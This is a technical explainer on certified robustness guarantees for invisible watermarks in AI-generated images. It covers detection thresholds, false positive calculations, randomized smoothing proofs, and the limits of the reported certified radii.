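# Certifiably robust watermarks for AI-generated images: what the guarantees cover and where they stop

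## How image watermarks are detected and what a certificate promises

An invisible image watermark is a signal in a picture that a viewer cannot see but a computer program can find. Companies that offer image generators, including Google, OpenAI and Stability AI, add these marks so that a detector can later recognise a picture as AI-generated. Papermakers were already using watermarks in the thirteenth century, working thin wire patterns into their moulds to leave the mill's sign in every sheet, as Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) recount in *SoK*, a survey of watermarks for AI-generated content.

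A watermark has to survive both ordinary edits, such as compression, and deliberate attempts to erase it. Developers have mostly trained their systems on the edits they expect, then measured how often detection still works. In *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) offered a stronger guarantee, which they describe as the first of its kind for images. Their guarantee, called a robustness certificate, is a proof that no change below a stated size can make the detector fail on a given picture. How much protection it provides depends on how detection works, how researchers measure the size of a change, and what the proof holds fixed.

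### Encoder, decoder and threshold

Many current watermarks are strings of bits. In the notation of Jiang and colleagues, a watermarking method has three parts: a "ground-truth" watermark w of m bits, an encoder that writes w into an image, and a decoder that reads m bits out of an image. The decoder outputs m bits even when the image has no watermark, so the detector has to compare them with w. The fraction of decoded bits that match w is called the bitwise accuracy, and the detector declares the image watermarked if this fraction is at least a detection threshold τ. With 30 bits and τ = 0.83, the watermark is still detected with up to five wrong bits.

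The encoder and decoder are usually neural networks that developers train together, so that the marked image looks like the original and the decoder can still recover the bits. HiDDeN, a 2018 system, established this design, and Jiang and colleagues built their experiments on it. Other watermarks carry no message. Their detectors compute a single score, such as the similarity between the image's features and a secret vector, and compare that score with a threshold.

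The encoder can act after generation or during it. A *post-hoc* mark is added to a finished picture, so it also works on photographs, but somebody can skip this separate step. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Stable Signature* that disabling one line of code turned off the watermark in the open-source release of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Their own *in-generation* method retrains the generator's last network, which turns a compressed representation into pixels, so that every picture it produces carries a fixed 48-bit signature. This takes fewer than 500 images and about a minute on one graphics processor. Another family of in-generation methods adds a pattern to the random noise a diffusion model starts from, and the detector runs the generation process backwards to estimate that noise.

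Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, argue that post-hoc marks are more exposed to manipulation because they are not part of the image's generation. But in *WARP*, a large benchmark, Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) found that the best post-hoc method came close to a strong in-generation one as long as the attacker did not regenerate the picture with another model. The distinction hardly matters for the certificates of Jiang and colleagues. Detection uses only the watermark decoder, so their proof concerns only the decoder and applies equally to an in-generation mark like Stable Signature.

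### Two attacks and two error rates

A removal attack causes a false negative by changing a watermarked image so that its bitwise accuracy falls below τ, while a forgery attack causes a false positive by changing an unmarked image so that its bitwise accuracy reaches τ. The false negative rate is the share of watermarked images that the detector misses, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked images that it flags. Lowering τ reduces the false negative rate but increases the false positive rate.

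Detectors also make errors when there is no attacker. Zhao and colleagues stress that a low false positive rate on untouched photographs does not show how a detector would fare against a determined forger. Definitions of forgery differ. Jiang and colleagues consider a forger who starts from an unmarked picture and may alter it only slightly. Zhao and colleagues consider a stricter requirement for cases where someone wants to hold a company responsible for an image. Under it, nobody without the key should be able to produce any marked image that the model did not output exactly. No robust detector can meet this requirement, because a user can edit a genuine output into something harmful and the mark will still be there. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose separate algorithms for detecting AI images and for assigning blame.

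### How often an unmarked image passes by chance

The usual way to choose τ treats the bits decoded from an unmarked image as fair coin tosses. The number of matches M then follows a binomial distribution. Jiang and colleagues use 30 bits and τ = 0.83. Since 0.83 × 30 = 24.9, an image needs at least 25 matches, and the chance of that is

P(M ≥ 25) = (142,506 + 27,405 + 4,060 + 435 + 30 + 1) / 2³⁰ = 174,437 / 1,073,741,824 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

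The terms in the bracket count the ways to get exactly 25, 26, 27, 28, 29 and 30 matches. The result is slightly above 10⁻⁴, although Jiang and colleagues state that it is below 10⁻⁴ for this threshold. Getting below 10⁻⁴ would require a threshold of 26 matches, which gives 3.0 × 10⁻⁵.

Rounding is the likely cause. *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks* (2024) also uses 30 bits, a limit of 10⁻⁴ and τ ≈ 0.83, but its detector flags an image if the accuracy *exceeds* τ or falls below 1 − τ. If the unrounded threshold is 25/30, that means at least 26 matches or at most 4. Fair coin flips would give one of these results with probability 5.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the limit. The rule "at least 0.83" also flags images with 25 matches. This difference doesn't affect the robustness proof, which works for any τ, but it would change the number of false alarms. If a platform received a billion images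 a day, a volume that Fernandez and colleagues use as an illustration, and every image were unmarked, requiring at least 25 matches would produce about 162,000 false alarms a day, while requiring at least 26 would produce about 30,000.

Longer strings greatly lower the false positive rate at nearly the same required accuracy. Fernandez and colleagues require 41 matches out of 48, for which the same sum gives a rate of 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. By contrast, a 30-bit watermark must match in every bit at a permitted rate of 10⁻⁸, because allowing one error gives 31/2³⁰, or 2.9 × 10⁻⁸. In tests by Abud and colleagues, the detector still found the 30-bit HiDDeN mark in 82% of attacked images at a permitted rate of 10⁻¹, but in 1% at 10⁻⁸.

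All of this assumes that the decoder's output bits on unmarked images behave like independent, fair coin flips, but a neural network's bits may not. The network responds to textures, edges and colours, many of which are common in ordinary photographs, so some bits may be 1 far more often than 0, and some may be correlated. Fernandez and colleagues found that their own decoder's bits on unmarked images were "correlated and highly biased". Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models*, ran three well-known decoders on a million images and found bias, correlation or both in each. For WavMark, an audio watermark, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) concludes that the theoretical guarantee is "not valid in practice".

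Small departures from fair, independent coin flips greatly change the chance of a high number of matches. If an unmarked image matched each of the 30 bits with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, the chance of at least 25 matches would be 5.7 × 10⁻³, about 35 times the fair-coin figure. Correlation between bits can have a larger effect. Suppose the bits came in six blocks of five, and each block was equally likely to match completely or not at all. At least 25 bits would then match whenever at least five blocks did, which happens 11% of the time. *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (2024) accounts for unequal bit probabilities with a parameter γ, which measures how far the bits depart from uniformly random ones, but it still assumes the bits are independent.

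However, the formula sometimes works well. *LaWa* (2024), which describes a 48-bit watermark added during image generation, reports fewer false alarms than theory predicts at thresholds above 33 matching bits. Abud and colleagues tested a 100-bit decoder on 100,000 unmarked photographs. A statistical test confirmed that the bits did not behave exactly like fair coin flips, but detection rates computed from theory and from data differed only slightly when the permitted false positive rate was 1% or less.

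These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate two probabilities, as Gesny and colleagues do. In the first, the image is fixed and the provider draws the secret string at random. The fair-coin calculation is then exact, whatever the decoder's biases, because each bit of a random string independently has an even chance of matching any fixed answer. Zhao and colleagues define the false positive rate this way. In the second, the string is fixed and the images vary, as when a provider uses one string for everything, and the decoder's biases can change the result. With ten randomly drawn secret vectors, Gesny and colleagues found good agreement between theory and measurement. But when they chose a vector that lined up with the decoder's bias, about one in a hundred unmarked images passed a test with a theoretical false positive rate of one in a million.

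The repair, called whitening, estimates the decoder's average output and correlations on a large set of unmarked images, then subtracts the average and removes the correlations. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) applies it to every detector before comparing them. After whitening, Gesny and colleagues found that theory and measurement agreed for any secret vector, but they could check this only down to rates of around 10⁻⁶, since rarer events need more images than they had. A provider that draws its string at random and whitens its decoder is probably close to the binomial figure, but this has to be measured for a given decoder and collection of images, because the binomial formula alone does not establish it.

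### Measuring the size of a change

A certificate needs a definition of "small". Write an image as a long list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, scaled from 0 to 1. A change δ is a list of the same length. Three measures of its size are common:

- the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute entries of δ;
- the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is ordinary Euclidean length;
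- the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute entry.

Papers on image quality more often report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For pixel values on a 0-to-1 scale, PSNR equals −10 · log₁₀(MSE), where MSE is the average squared entry of δ. A higher PSNR means the two images are closer.

A colour image of 128 × 128 pixels, the size Jiang and colleagues used, has 49,152 entries. Suppose one change raises the red value of a single pixel by 0.03 and lowers its green value by 0.04, while another changes every entry by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit file.

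| Measure | One pixel, by 0.03 and −0.04 | Every entry, by 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.07 | 193 |
| ℓ2 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| PSNR | 72.9 dB | 48.1 dB |

The second change is ten times smaller in ℓ∞ but 17 times larger in ℓ2, so a certificate that looks large in one norm can look small in another. The values also depend on the pixel scale and the number of pixels. With pixel values from 0 to 255, all three norms would be 255 times as large. An ℓ2 change of 0.87 spread over a 512 × 512 image corresponds to about 60 dB, which is much fainter than a change at 48 dB.

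None of these measures matches how much change a viewer notices. Shifting a picture of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel flips nearly every entry between 0 and 1. For a 128 × 128 image, this gives an ℓ2 distance of about 220, although the picture looks the same. Rotations, shifts and similar changes therefore need their own certificates.

### What a robustness certificate states

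The definition of Jiang and colleagues reads as follows. For an image x there are two numbers, a lower bound and an upper bound, such that for every change δ with ℓ2 norm below R,

lower(x) ≤ bitwise accuracy of x + δ ≤ upper(x).

No removal attack within R can succeed on a watermarked image x if lower(x) is at least τ, and no forgery within R can succeed on an unmarked x if upper(x) is below τ. The largest R for which the relevant condition holds is the image's certified radius. Jiang and colleagues compute the bounds by randomized smoothing, which runs the decoder on many noisy copies of the image. The guarantee therefore applies to the smoothed detector, not the original one, and holds with a stated confidence, which was 99.9% in their experiments.

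The detector is fixed first, then the image, then the bounds for that image. The attacker then chooses a change, which may be *any* change in the set. Jiang and colleagues let this attacker know the watermark string, the encoder and decoder parameters, and the smoothing procedure. The proof does not depend on keeping these secret, because no change within the radius is damaging.

A certificate's guarantee holds even when the attacker can choose a different attack for each image, a case that testing one fixed attack at a time doesn't cover. Suppose there are 100 watermarked images and 100 attacks, and each attack defeats the detector on exactly one image, a different one each time. Testing each attack separately would give a false negative rate of 1%, but an attacker who could choose the attack for each image would achieve 100%.

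The definition applies to "any image" in the sense that every image has some lower bound, but that bound may be zero, in which case the certificate guarantees nothing. Jiang and colleagues therefore report a certified false negative rate, the share of watermarked test images whose lower bound at radius R falls short of τ. The certified false positive rate is the share of unmarked images whose upper bound reaches τ. For an image counted in either rate, the proof has failed, but a successful attack may or may not exist.

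The size of the change that embeds the watermark also limits any such radius. If the encoder marks a picture with a change of size d, undoing that change removes the mark, and applying it to the unmarked picture forges one. So if the detector judges both pictures correctly, neither can have a certified radius larger than d. This limit is about 2.2 in ℓ2 norm for a 128 × 128 image marked at a PSNR of 40 dB, and lower for a fainter watermark.

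The same form of guarantee works for other sets of changes. *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026) treats the watermark check as a yes-or-no classifier whose output must stay the same for every parameter in a set. These parameters can describe changes to pixel values or movements of the image's coordinates.

### Three promises under one word

Papers use "certified" and "provable" to mean at least three different things. One is the guarantee just described, that the decision for a given image holds under every change in a stated set.

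A certificate can also promise a controlled false positive rate on unaltered images. Gesny and colleagues use "certified" in this sense when they contrast watermarks with forensic detectors, whose error rates are known only from experiments. *Luminark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "probabilistically-certified" in the same sense. Its proof is a binomial sum for a fixed image and a random secret pattern, while its resistance to editing is tested rather than proved. A detector that scans billions of pictures is useless without a controlled false positive rate, but this guarantee places no limit on what an attacker can do, and a detector that never flags anything would satisfy it while missing every watermark.

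The third type of guarantee bounds an error rate over a population, for example by limiting the share of unmarked images from some source that will be flagged. The RAW watermarking framework offers a guarantee of this type. Such a guarantee gives no assurance about any particular image, and it usually requires future images to resemble the sample used to derive the bound. The certified error rates of Jiang and colleagues are similar, but they count individual certificates on a test set of 1,000 AI-generated images for each of three generators. Extending these rates to all images takes a further statistical argument.

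(Certified watermarks for a model's weights, such as those of Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, and Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cert-LAS*, protect a different object: they help an owner to prove that someone copied the model, and their bounds concern changes to its parameters, not to a picture.)

### How a certificate differs from a passed test

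Most evidence about watermark robustness comes from testing a list of distortions rather than from any of these guarantees. WARP is the largest such effort, with 32 watermarking methods, 34 attacks and more than 2.8 million processed images. *What Breaks Local Watermarks?* (2026) defines 55 conditions, including rotations by fixed angles of 5, 10, 30, 45, 60 and 90 degrees and by angles drawn from a range. It samples one setting for each image and condition, and describes its brightness and blur values as "not an exhaustive sweep".

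Detection can change a lot between tested settings. *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* (2026) reports detection scores for watermarks in a diffusion model's starting noise. In one series, the strictest score is a perfect 1.000 after rotations of 1, 2 and 90 degrees, but 0.605 at 5 degrees, 0.008 at 10 degrees, 0.110 at 15 degrees and 0.002 at 45 degrees. Someone who had tested only 2 and 90 degrees would have concluded that the mark survives rotation. Interpolation would not have helped, because the scores do not fall steadily with the angle.

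Tests can include strong edits that lie far outside any set for which a proof exists, such as regenerating the whole picture with another AI model. WARP found regeneration to be among the most damaging attacks. Within a certified set, the best known attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case false negative rate, and the certified rate gives an upper bound for the same images. A large gap between the two means that a better attack or a better proof remains to be found.

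## Certifying a decoder by adding random noise

A proof that no change within a given radius can defeat a detector must cover every such change at once, which is hard to do by analysing the decoder's network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no exact verification method had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes. Randomized smoothing uses only the decoder's outputs, combining its answers on many noisy copies of the image. The combined answer can change only gradually as the image changes, however erratic the decoder is, and this is enough for a proof.

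### How far two noise clouds overlap

The basic result concerns a classifier, a program that assigns each picture to a class. A base classifier f has two possible answers, A and B. Given a picture x, its smoothed version returns whichever answer f gives more often on x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise, meaning an independent random number for each entry of the image, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Suppose f answers A on a share p of these noisy copies, with p above one half, and an attacker then adds a change δ to x. The result gives a length that δ must reach before A can lose its majority.

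The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and those of x + δ form a cloud of the same shape centred on x + δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the two clouds overlap heavily, so f receives nearly the same mix of pictures in both cases. The proof gives an upper bound on how much the remaining difference can affect the result.

1. Gaussian noise spreads equally in every direction, so the clouds differ only along the line from x to x + δ. Let t be a noisy picture's position along this line, measured from x in units of σ. In the original cloud, t has a standard normal distribution. In the shifted cloud it has the same spread, but its mean is s = ‖δ‖/σ, where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the change.
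2. The density of the shifted cloud divided by that of the original is exp(st − s²/2), which increases with t. After the shift, pictures with low t become rarer and pictures with high t become more common.
3. The worst classifier for the defender gives the answer A exactly where pictures become rarest, which means at every t below some cutoff c. Since A must cover a share p of the original cloud, Φ(c) = p, where Φ(c) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most c. So c = Φ⁻¹(p).
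4. In the shifted cloud, the share of pictures below c is Φ(c − s) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). No classifier with the same p can do worse.

A keeps its majority as long as this last share exceeds one half, which happens when the expression inside the outer Φ is positive. The certified radius is therefore

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.1, a share of 80% gives a radius of 0.084, 90% gives 0.128, 99% gives 0.233 and 99.9% gives 0.309.

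The derivation assumes nothing about f, so it covers networks of any size or design, but it must also allow for the worst possible f. Cohen and colleagues proved that R is the largest radius anyone can derive from p and σ alone, because for any longer change there is a classifier with the same p whose smoothed answer flips. That classifier is the one in step 3, with a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. A real decoder's boundary probably looks different, so its smoothed version may well withstand changes longer than R, but proving this would require knowing more about the network.

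The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. For a 128 × 128 colour image, noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical ℓ2 length of 0.1 × √49,152 ≈ 22, about 70 times the radius of 0.309. The noise is also ten times as large as a watermark embedded at 40 dB, which has a root-mean-square size of 0.01 per entry. A decoder can still read such a mark by combining evidence from thousands of entries, but it usually has to be trained to do so.

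### From majority votes to medians

A watermark detector compares the bitwise accuracy with a threshold, but a majority vote between classes does not directly produce a number to compare. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) extended smoothing to functions with numerical outputs in order to handle object detectors, which output the coordinates of a box around each object. The smoothed function returns the median of f(x + ε), the value that half of the outputs on noisy copies fall below.

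The certificate for the median follows from the argument about clouds. Choose any value y and ask of each noisy copy whether f is at most y. This is a yes-or-no question, so a change of length up to R can raise the share of "yes" answers from q to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + R/σ). If q is below Φ(−R/σ), the raised share is still below one half. More than half of the copies then still score above y after the attack, and so the median cannot have fallen below y. The median after any attack within R therefore lies between two percentiles of the scores on the original picture:

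percentile Φ(−R/σ) ≤ median after the attack ≤ percentile Φ(R/σ).

At R = σ, the bounds are the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles of the noisy copies' scores. At R = 2σ they are the 2.3rd and 97.7th, and at R = 3σ the lower bound is the 0.13th. The bound is therefore good when the scores cluster tightly, but poor when even a small share of noisy copies scores badly.

Chiang and colleagues also considered using the average instead of the median. The average has a bound too, but it depends only on the average score and the lowest and highest possible scores, so it is no tighter when the scores are close together.

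In their own tests on the object detector YOLOv3, smoothing with σ = 0.25 cut a standard accuracy score from 48.7% to about 32%, and the certified score at a radius of 0.36 was only about 4%. An attack within that radius lowered the share of objects found by just 1.1%, so they concluded that the bound is probably quite loose. The technique is easier to apply to watermarks because a watermark detector outputs one number, while an object detector outputs boxes that can appear, vanish and change order from one noisy copy to the next.

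### Three smoothed decoders

Jiang and colleagues built three smoothed watermark decoders on these results. All three make N copies of the image, add a separate noise pattern to each, and run the original decoder on every copy. They differ only in how they combine the N decoded strings. Gong, one of the method's designers, explains the steps in the lecture *Robust Detectors*.

The bit-by-bit decoder (which the designers call multi-class smoothing) takes a majority vote on each bit and compares the resulting string with the watermark w. Each bit is a classifier with two answers, so it has its own certified radius rᵢ = σ · Φ⁻¹(pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of noisy copies that agree with the majority on bit i. For a watermark of m bits and an attack of size R, the bounds are

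lower(x) = (number of bits that the vote gets right and that have rᵢ ≥ R) / m,

upper(x) = 1 − (number of bits that the vote gets wrong and that have rᵢ ≥ R) / m.

The lower bound writes off every bit with a radius below R, even if no single change could flip all of them together.

The multi-label decoder treats the watermark as a set, namely the positions where w has a 1. On each noisy copy, the base decoder picks the k′ positions that it rates most likely to be 1. The smoothed decoder counts how often each position comes up, sets the k most frequent ones to 1 and sets the rest to 0. Jiang and colleagues made both k and k′ equal to the number of ones in w. The bound comes from *MultiGuard* (2022), which proved that a smoothed classifier with several labels per image keeps a minimum number of correct labels under any change of limited ℓ2 length. If at least e of the true positions are certain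 to remain among the k chosen ones, then

lower(x) = 1 − (number of ones in w + k − 2e) / m.

Suppose w has 15 ones among its 30 bits, k is 15 and e is 12. In the worst case three ones have dropped out and three zeros have taken their places, so six bits are wrong and the bound is 0.8. For forgery, if at least e′ false positions are certain to remain among the chosen ones, then

upper(x) = 1 − (number of ones in w − k + 2e′) / m.

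To find e, the proof ranks the true positions and the false positions separately by how often they are picked across the noisy copies. If fewer than e true positions stayed among the chosen k, then at least k − e + 1 false positions would be among them, and at least one of the e most often picked true positions would be missing. The proof therefore lowers the frequency p of the e-th most often picked true position to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ), the lowest value the attack can force. It raises the frequency of the (k − e + 1)-th most often picked false position by the same formula, with a plus sign in place of the minus. If the lowered frequency still exceeds the raised one, e is certified. A refinement considers several positions together. Exactly k′ positions are picked for each noisy copy, so gains for some positions limit the gains for others.

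The regression decoder never forms a combined string. It compares each of the N decoded strings with w, which gives N bitwise accuracies, and takes their median. Its bounds are the percentiles from the previous derivation:

lower(x) = percentile Φ(−R/σ) of the bitwise accuracy under noise,

upper(x) = percentile Φ(R/σ) of the bitwise accuracy under noise.

### Why regression usually certifies more

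In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, regression had lower certified error rates than the other two decoders for both removal and forgery. They attribute this to the bitwise accuracy, which combines all the bits of one noisy copy and so accounts for correlations between bits. A worked example shows where the advantage comes from and that regression does not always have it.

Suppose that each of 30 bits is right 80% of the time under noise, independently of the others, and that the attack has size R = σ. The bit-by-bit decoder certifies nothing, because a bit must be right in Φ(1) = 84.1% of noisy copies to have a radius of σ. The multi-label decoder also certifies nothing if noisy copies pick each true position 80% of the time and each false one 20% of the time. The worst-case shift lowers the 80% to 43.7% and raises the 20% to 56.3%, so false positions could be picked more often than true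 ones. Smoothing by the average would guarantee an accuracy of 0.437, or about 13 of the 30 bits.

For regression, the number of correct bits per copy follows a binomial distribution. About 12.9% of copies have 21 or fewer correct bits, and 23.9% have 22 or fewer. The 15.9th percentile is 22 bits, so regression certifies an accuracy of 22/30, or about 0.73.

This is still below the threshold of τ = 0.83, which requires 25 bits. The regression decoder would miss this watermark even without an attack, since the median copy has only 24 correct bits. Although regression certifies more bits at R = σ, the bit-by-bit vote is better for detecting this watermark, because voting corrects independent errors before the comparison with w. It recovers all 30 bits without an attack, and its accuracy stays above τ for any change shorter than 0.84σ.

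The order reverses when the base decoder is more robust to noise. The table gives the radius within which detection is certain at 25 of 30 bits, again assuming independent errors and exact probabilities.

| Chance that each bit is right under noise | Bit by bit | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84σ | none |
| 90% | 1.28σ | 1.45σ |
| 95% | 1.64σ | 2.72σ |
| 99% | 2.33σ | 4.90σ |

The two methods give equally strong guarantees when each bit is right a little under 89% of the time. Above that, regression gives the stronger guarantee because it accounts for the attacker having to use a single change δ against all the bits at once. The bit-by-bit bound assumes the attacker can use all of δ against each bit separately, then adds up the damage. The regression bound depends on how often the whole string has fewer than 25 correct bits. If each bit is right 95% of the time, this happens in only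 0.33% of the noisy copies, so the median is well above the threshold.

Regression's advantage depends on how the errors are spread over the copies. If all 30 bits failed on the same 5% of copies, regression would certify 1.64σ, the same as the bit-by-bit vote. The bit-by-bit bound uses only the frequencies of individual bits, which would be no different if the errors were independent. Regression's better results in the experiments therefore suggest that the noise-trained decoder was accurate under noise and that its bits did not all fail at once.

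### Estimating the bounds from samples

Nobody can compute the exact probabilities for a neural network, so the detector estimates them from the N noisy copies and allows for sampling error. Jiang and colleagues used N = 10,000 and a confidence level of 99.9% (a failure probability of α = 0.001).

For the bit-by-bit decoder, the number of copies that agree on a given bit follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to bound a proportion from a count, turns this number into a lower bound on pᵢ. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.8875 and the bit's radius shrinks from 1.28σ to 1.21σ. All 30 bounds have to hold together, so the Bonferroni correction gives each one a failure probability of α/30, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. This works even if the bits are correlated, because the chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the separate chances.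 The multi-label decoder uses the same correction, with lower bounds for the true positions and upper bounds for the false ones.

Regression needs only one percentile for each bound, so it does not have to divide α among the bits. The detector sorts the N accuracies from lowest to highest. Writing q for Φ(−R/σ), it takes as its lower bound the l-th lowest accuracy, where l is the largest whole number with

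P(at least l of N copies fall at or below the true q-th percentile) ≥ 1 − α.

The number of copies at or below that percentile is at least as large as a binomial variable with N trials and probability q, so l is easy to calculate. (Jiang and colleagues' printed formula sorts the accuracies in descending order and starts its sum at one copy, but the guarantee requires ascending order and a sum that starts at zero.) With σ = 0.1 and N = 10,000, the bound is roughly the 1,470th lowest accuracy at R = 0.1, the 180th lowest at R = 0.2 and the fourth lowest at R = 0.3. A picture therefore has a certified radius of 0.3 only if at most three of its 10,000 noisy copies decode to fewer than 25 correct bits.

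The certificate applies to the exact median over all possible noise, but a working detector estimates that median from a finite sample. Cohen and colleagues describe a corresponding weakness in classifiers. An attacker who stays just inside the radius may be able to push the vote close to an even split, where the sampled answer becomes unreliable. They suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the majority keeps a margin. For a watermark, clearly more than half of the noisy copies would have to stay above τ.

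### Certified error rates in the experiments

Jiang and colleagues trained a separate HiDDeN encoder and decoder on 10,000 AI-generated images for each of three generators: Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E. The unmarked test images, 1,000 for each generator, came from three public collections. The default smoothing noise was σ = 0.1.

They plotted the certified false negative and false positive rates for R between 0 and 0.4. These rates are the shares of marked and unmarked test images, respectively, for which the proof fails. Both can only rise as R grows, because a larger radius gives the attacker more choices.

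Training the decoder on noisy images made the certified false negative rate much smaller and the certified false positive rate slightly smaller. An ordinary HiDDeN decoder learns to read clean watermarked images, but smoothing gives it images with strong noise. In the noise-trained version, a layer between the encoder and the decoder adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every watermarked training image. Jiang and colleagues call this adversarial training, although the noise is random rather than chosen by an attacker. The gain does not come from a more visible watermark, because they tuned the two versions to have almost the same visual quality. Average structural similarity to the original images, where 1 means identical, was 0.943 with ordinary training and 0.941 with noise training.

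It makes sense that the training helps removal certificates more than forgery certificates. A removal certificate requires the decoder to work well on nearly every noisy copy of a marked image, which is what it is trained to do. A forgery certificate requires only that noisy copies of an unmarked image rarely match w, which may already be true of an untrained decoder. If the bits decoded from those copies were fair coin flips, 25 or more would match w on 0.016% of copies, and the exact certified radius would be 3.6σ.

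Raising the threshold τ lowers the false-positive rate but raises the false-negative rate, with or without an attacker. Jiang and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.73, 0.78, 0.83, 0.88 and 0.93, which for 30 bits means at least 22, 24, 25, 27 and 28 matches. In the worked example with bits that are right 95% of the time, raising the requirement from 25 to 28 matches cuts the radius from 2.72σ to 0.89σ. Lowering it to 22 would lengthen the radius, but if the bits decoded from unmarked images behave like fair coin flips, 0.8% of those images would reach 22 matches, about 50 times as many as would reach 25.

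They compared smoothing noise of σ = 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and found that certified robustness suffers when σ is too small or too large. When σ is small, a given R is many multiples of σ, so the lower bound comes from the very lowest scores. Noise with a large σ makes decoding less accurate. The default training noise was 0.1, and they mention no change to it for this comparison. If it stayed at 0.1, some of the loss at 0.2 and 0.3 may have occurred because the decoder faced stronger noise than it was trained on, and matching the training noise to the smoothing noise could make larger values of σ more useful.

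Jiang and colleagues also attacked the base and smoothed decoders directly, using N = 100 to save computation. As they lowered the JPEG quality setting from 99 to 20, the base decoder's false negative rate on Stable Diffusion images rose to 0.25, while the smoothed decoder's stayed close to 0. The certificate does not explain this test result, because heavy JPEG compression changes an image by far more than any certified radius. For an image of this size, a compression error of 30 dB corresponds to an ℓ2 change of 7.0. Noise training may partly explain the smoothed decoder's resistance, if the base decoder in this comparison was not also trained with noise.

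They tried three deliberate attacks as well:

- A black-box attacker, who could only query the detector, began with a compressed picture that already evaded detection and then shrank the change step by step. For the same number of queries, up to 2,000, the attacker needed larger changes against the smoothed decoder. The successful changes were plotted on a scale of 7 to 13 in ℓ2 norm.
- A white-box attacker used the decoder's parameters to find a change of up to 2.0 in ℓ2 norm. Both decoders had error rates near 0 for small changes, and beyond a certain size the smoothed decoder failed less often.
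- An adaptive white-box attacker also imitated the smoothing, by drawing 100 noise patterns and optimising against the copy with the median accuracy. The pattern was the same.

The black-box forgery attack failed completely against the smoothed decoder at τ = 0.83, so Jiang and colleagues lowered τ to 0.63 to compare the two decoders.

The tested and certified forgery results are hard to compare directly because the attack experiments used a two-tailed detector, which also flags images with unusually low bitwise accuracy. A forger can therefore succeed by pushing the accuracy far enough in either direction, but the certified false positive rate covers only upward changes. Covering both would also require lower(x) to stay above the lower cutoff, which the same theorem can establish.

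### The ceiling set by sampling

In principle the certified radius has no upper limit, because Φ⁻¹(p) grows without bound as p approaches 1. In practice a finite sample can never show that p is 1. Cohen and colleagues work through the best possible case, in which all N noisy copies give the right answer. If the true share were p, this would happen with probability pᴺ. At a failure probability of α, the sample rules out only those values of p for which pᴺ is below α, so the best lower bound on p is α^(1/N). The largest radius that anyone can certify in this way is therefore

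R_max = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

For α = 0.001 and N = 10,000, the lower bound is 0.99931 and R_max is 3.20σ, or 0.32 when σ = 0.1. The same limit applies to regression. Certifying a radius R requires 99.9% confidence that at least one of the 10,000 sampled accuracies falls at or below the relevant percentile, and beyond 3.20σ accuracies that low are too rare to appear reliably in the sample. For the bit-by-bit decoder, the Bonferroni correction lowers the limit slightly, to 3.08σ.

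| Noisy copies per picture | Ceiling | Ceiling for σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 0.43 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds less to the certified radius than the one before, and the decoder must run once on each copy. Reaching a radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 copies, and 5σ about 24 million.

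The ceiling explains part of the experimental curves. With σ = 0.1, both certified error rates must reach 100% by R = 0.32, however good the decoder is. With σ = 0.05, they must reach it by R = 0.16. At σ = 0.2 and 0.3, the ceilings are 0.64 and 0.96, beyond the plotted range, so any failures in the plots come from the decoder's errors under noise. This suggests that stronger noise, with a decoder trained to withstand it, is a more promising way to reach large radii than more sampling.

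In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p) to perceptual hashes, the short codes that platforms use to recognise re-uploaded pictures. They smoothed the decision about whether two pictures match, and slightly adjusted each reference picture before publication so that its near-duplicates would match more reliably under noise. The certified radius was about 0.3 for all eight hashes tested, which is of the same order as the radii for watermarks. Watermark encoders could make a similar adjustment, since an encoder also controls the picture before anyone else receives it.

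### What the radius means for a picture

Spread over a 128 × 128 colour image, a change of length 0.32 has a root-mean-square size of 0.32 / √49,152 = 0.00144 per entry. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is 0.37 of one step in an 8-bit file. The corresponding PSNR is

−20 · log₁₀(0.00144) ≈ 57 dB.

Jiang and colleagues do not state their pixel scale. Code for neural networks often uses values from −1 to 1, and on that scale the same radius would be half as large in grey levels, at 0.18 of a level and about 63 dB. The figures that follow assume a scale of 0 to 1, which gives the larger radius.

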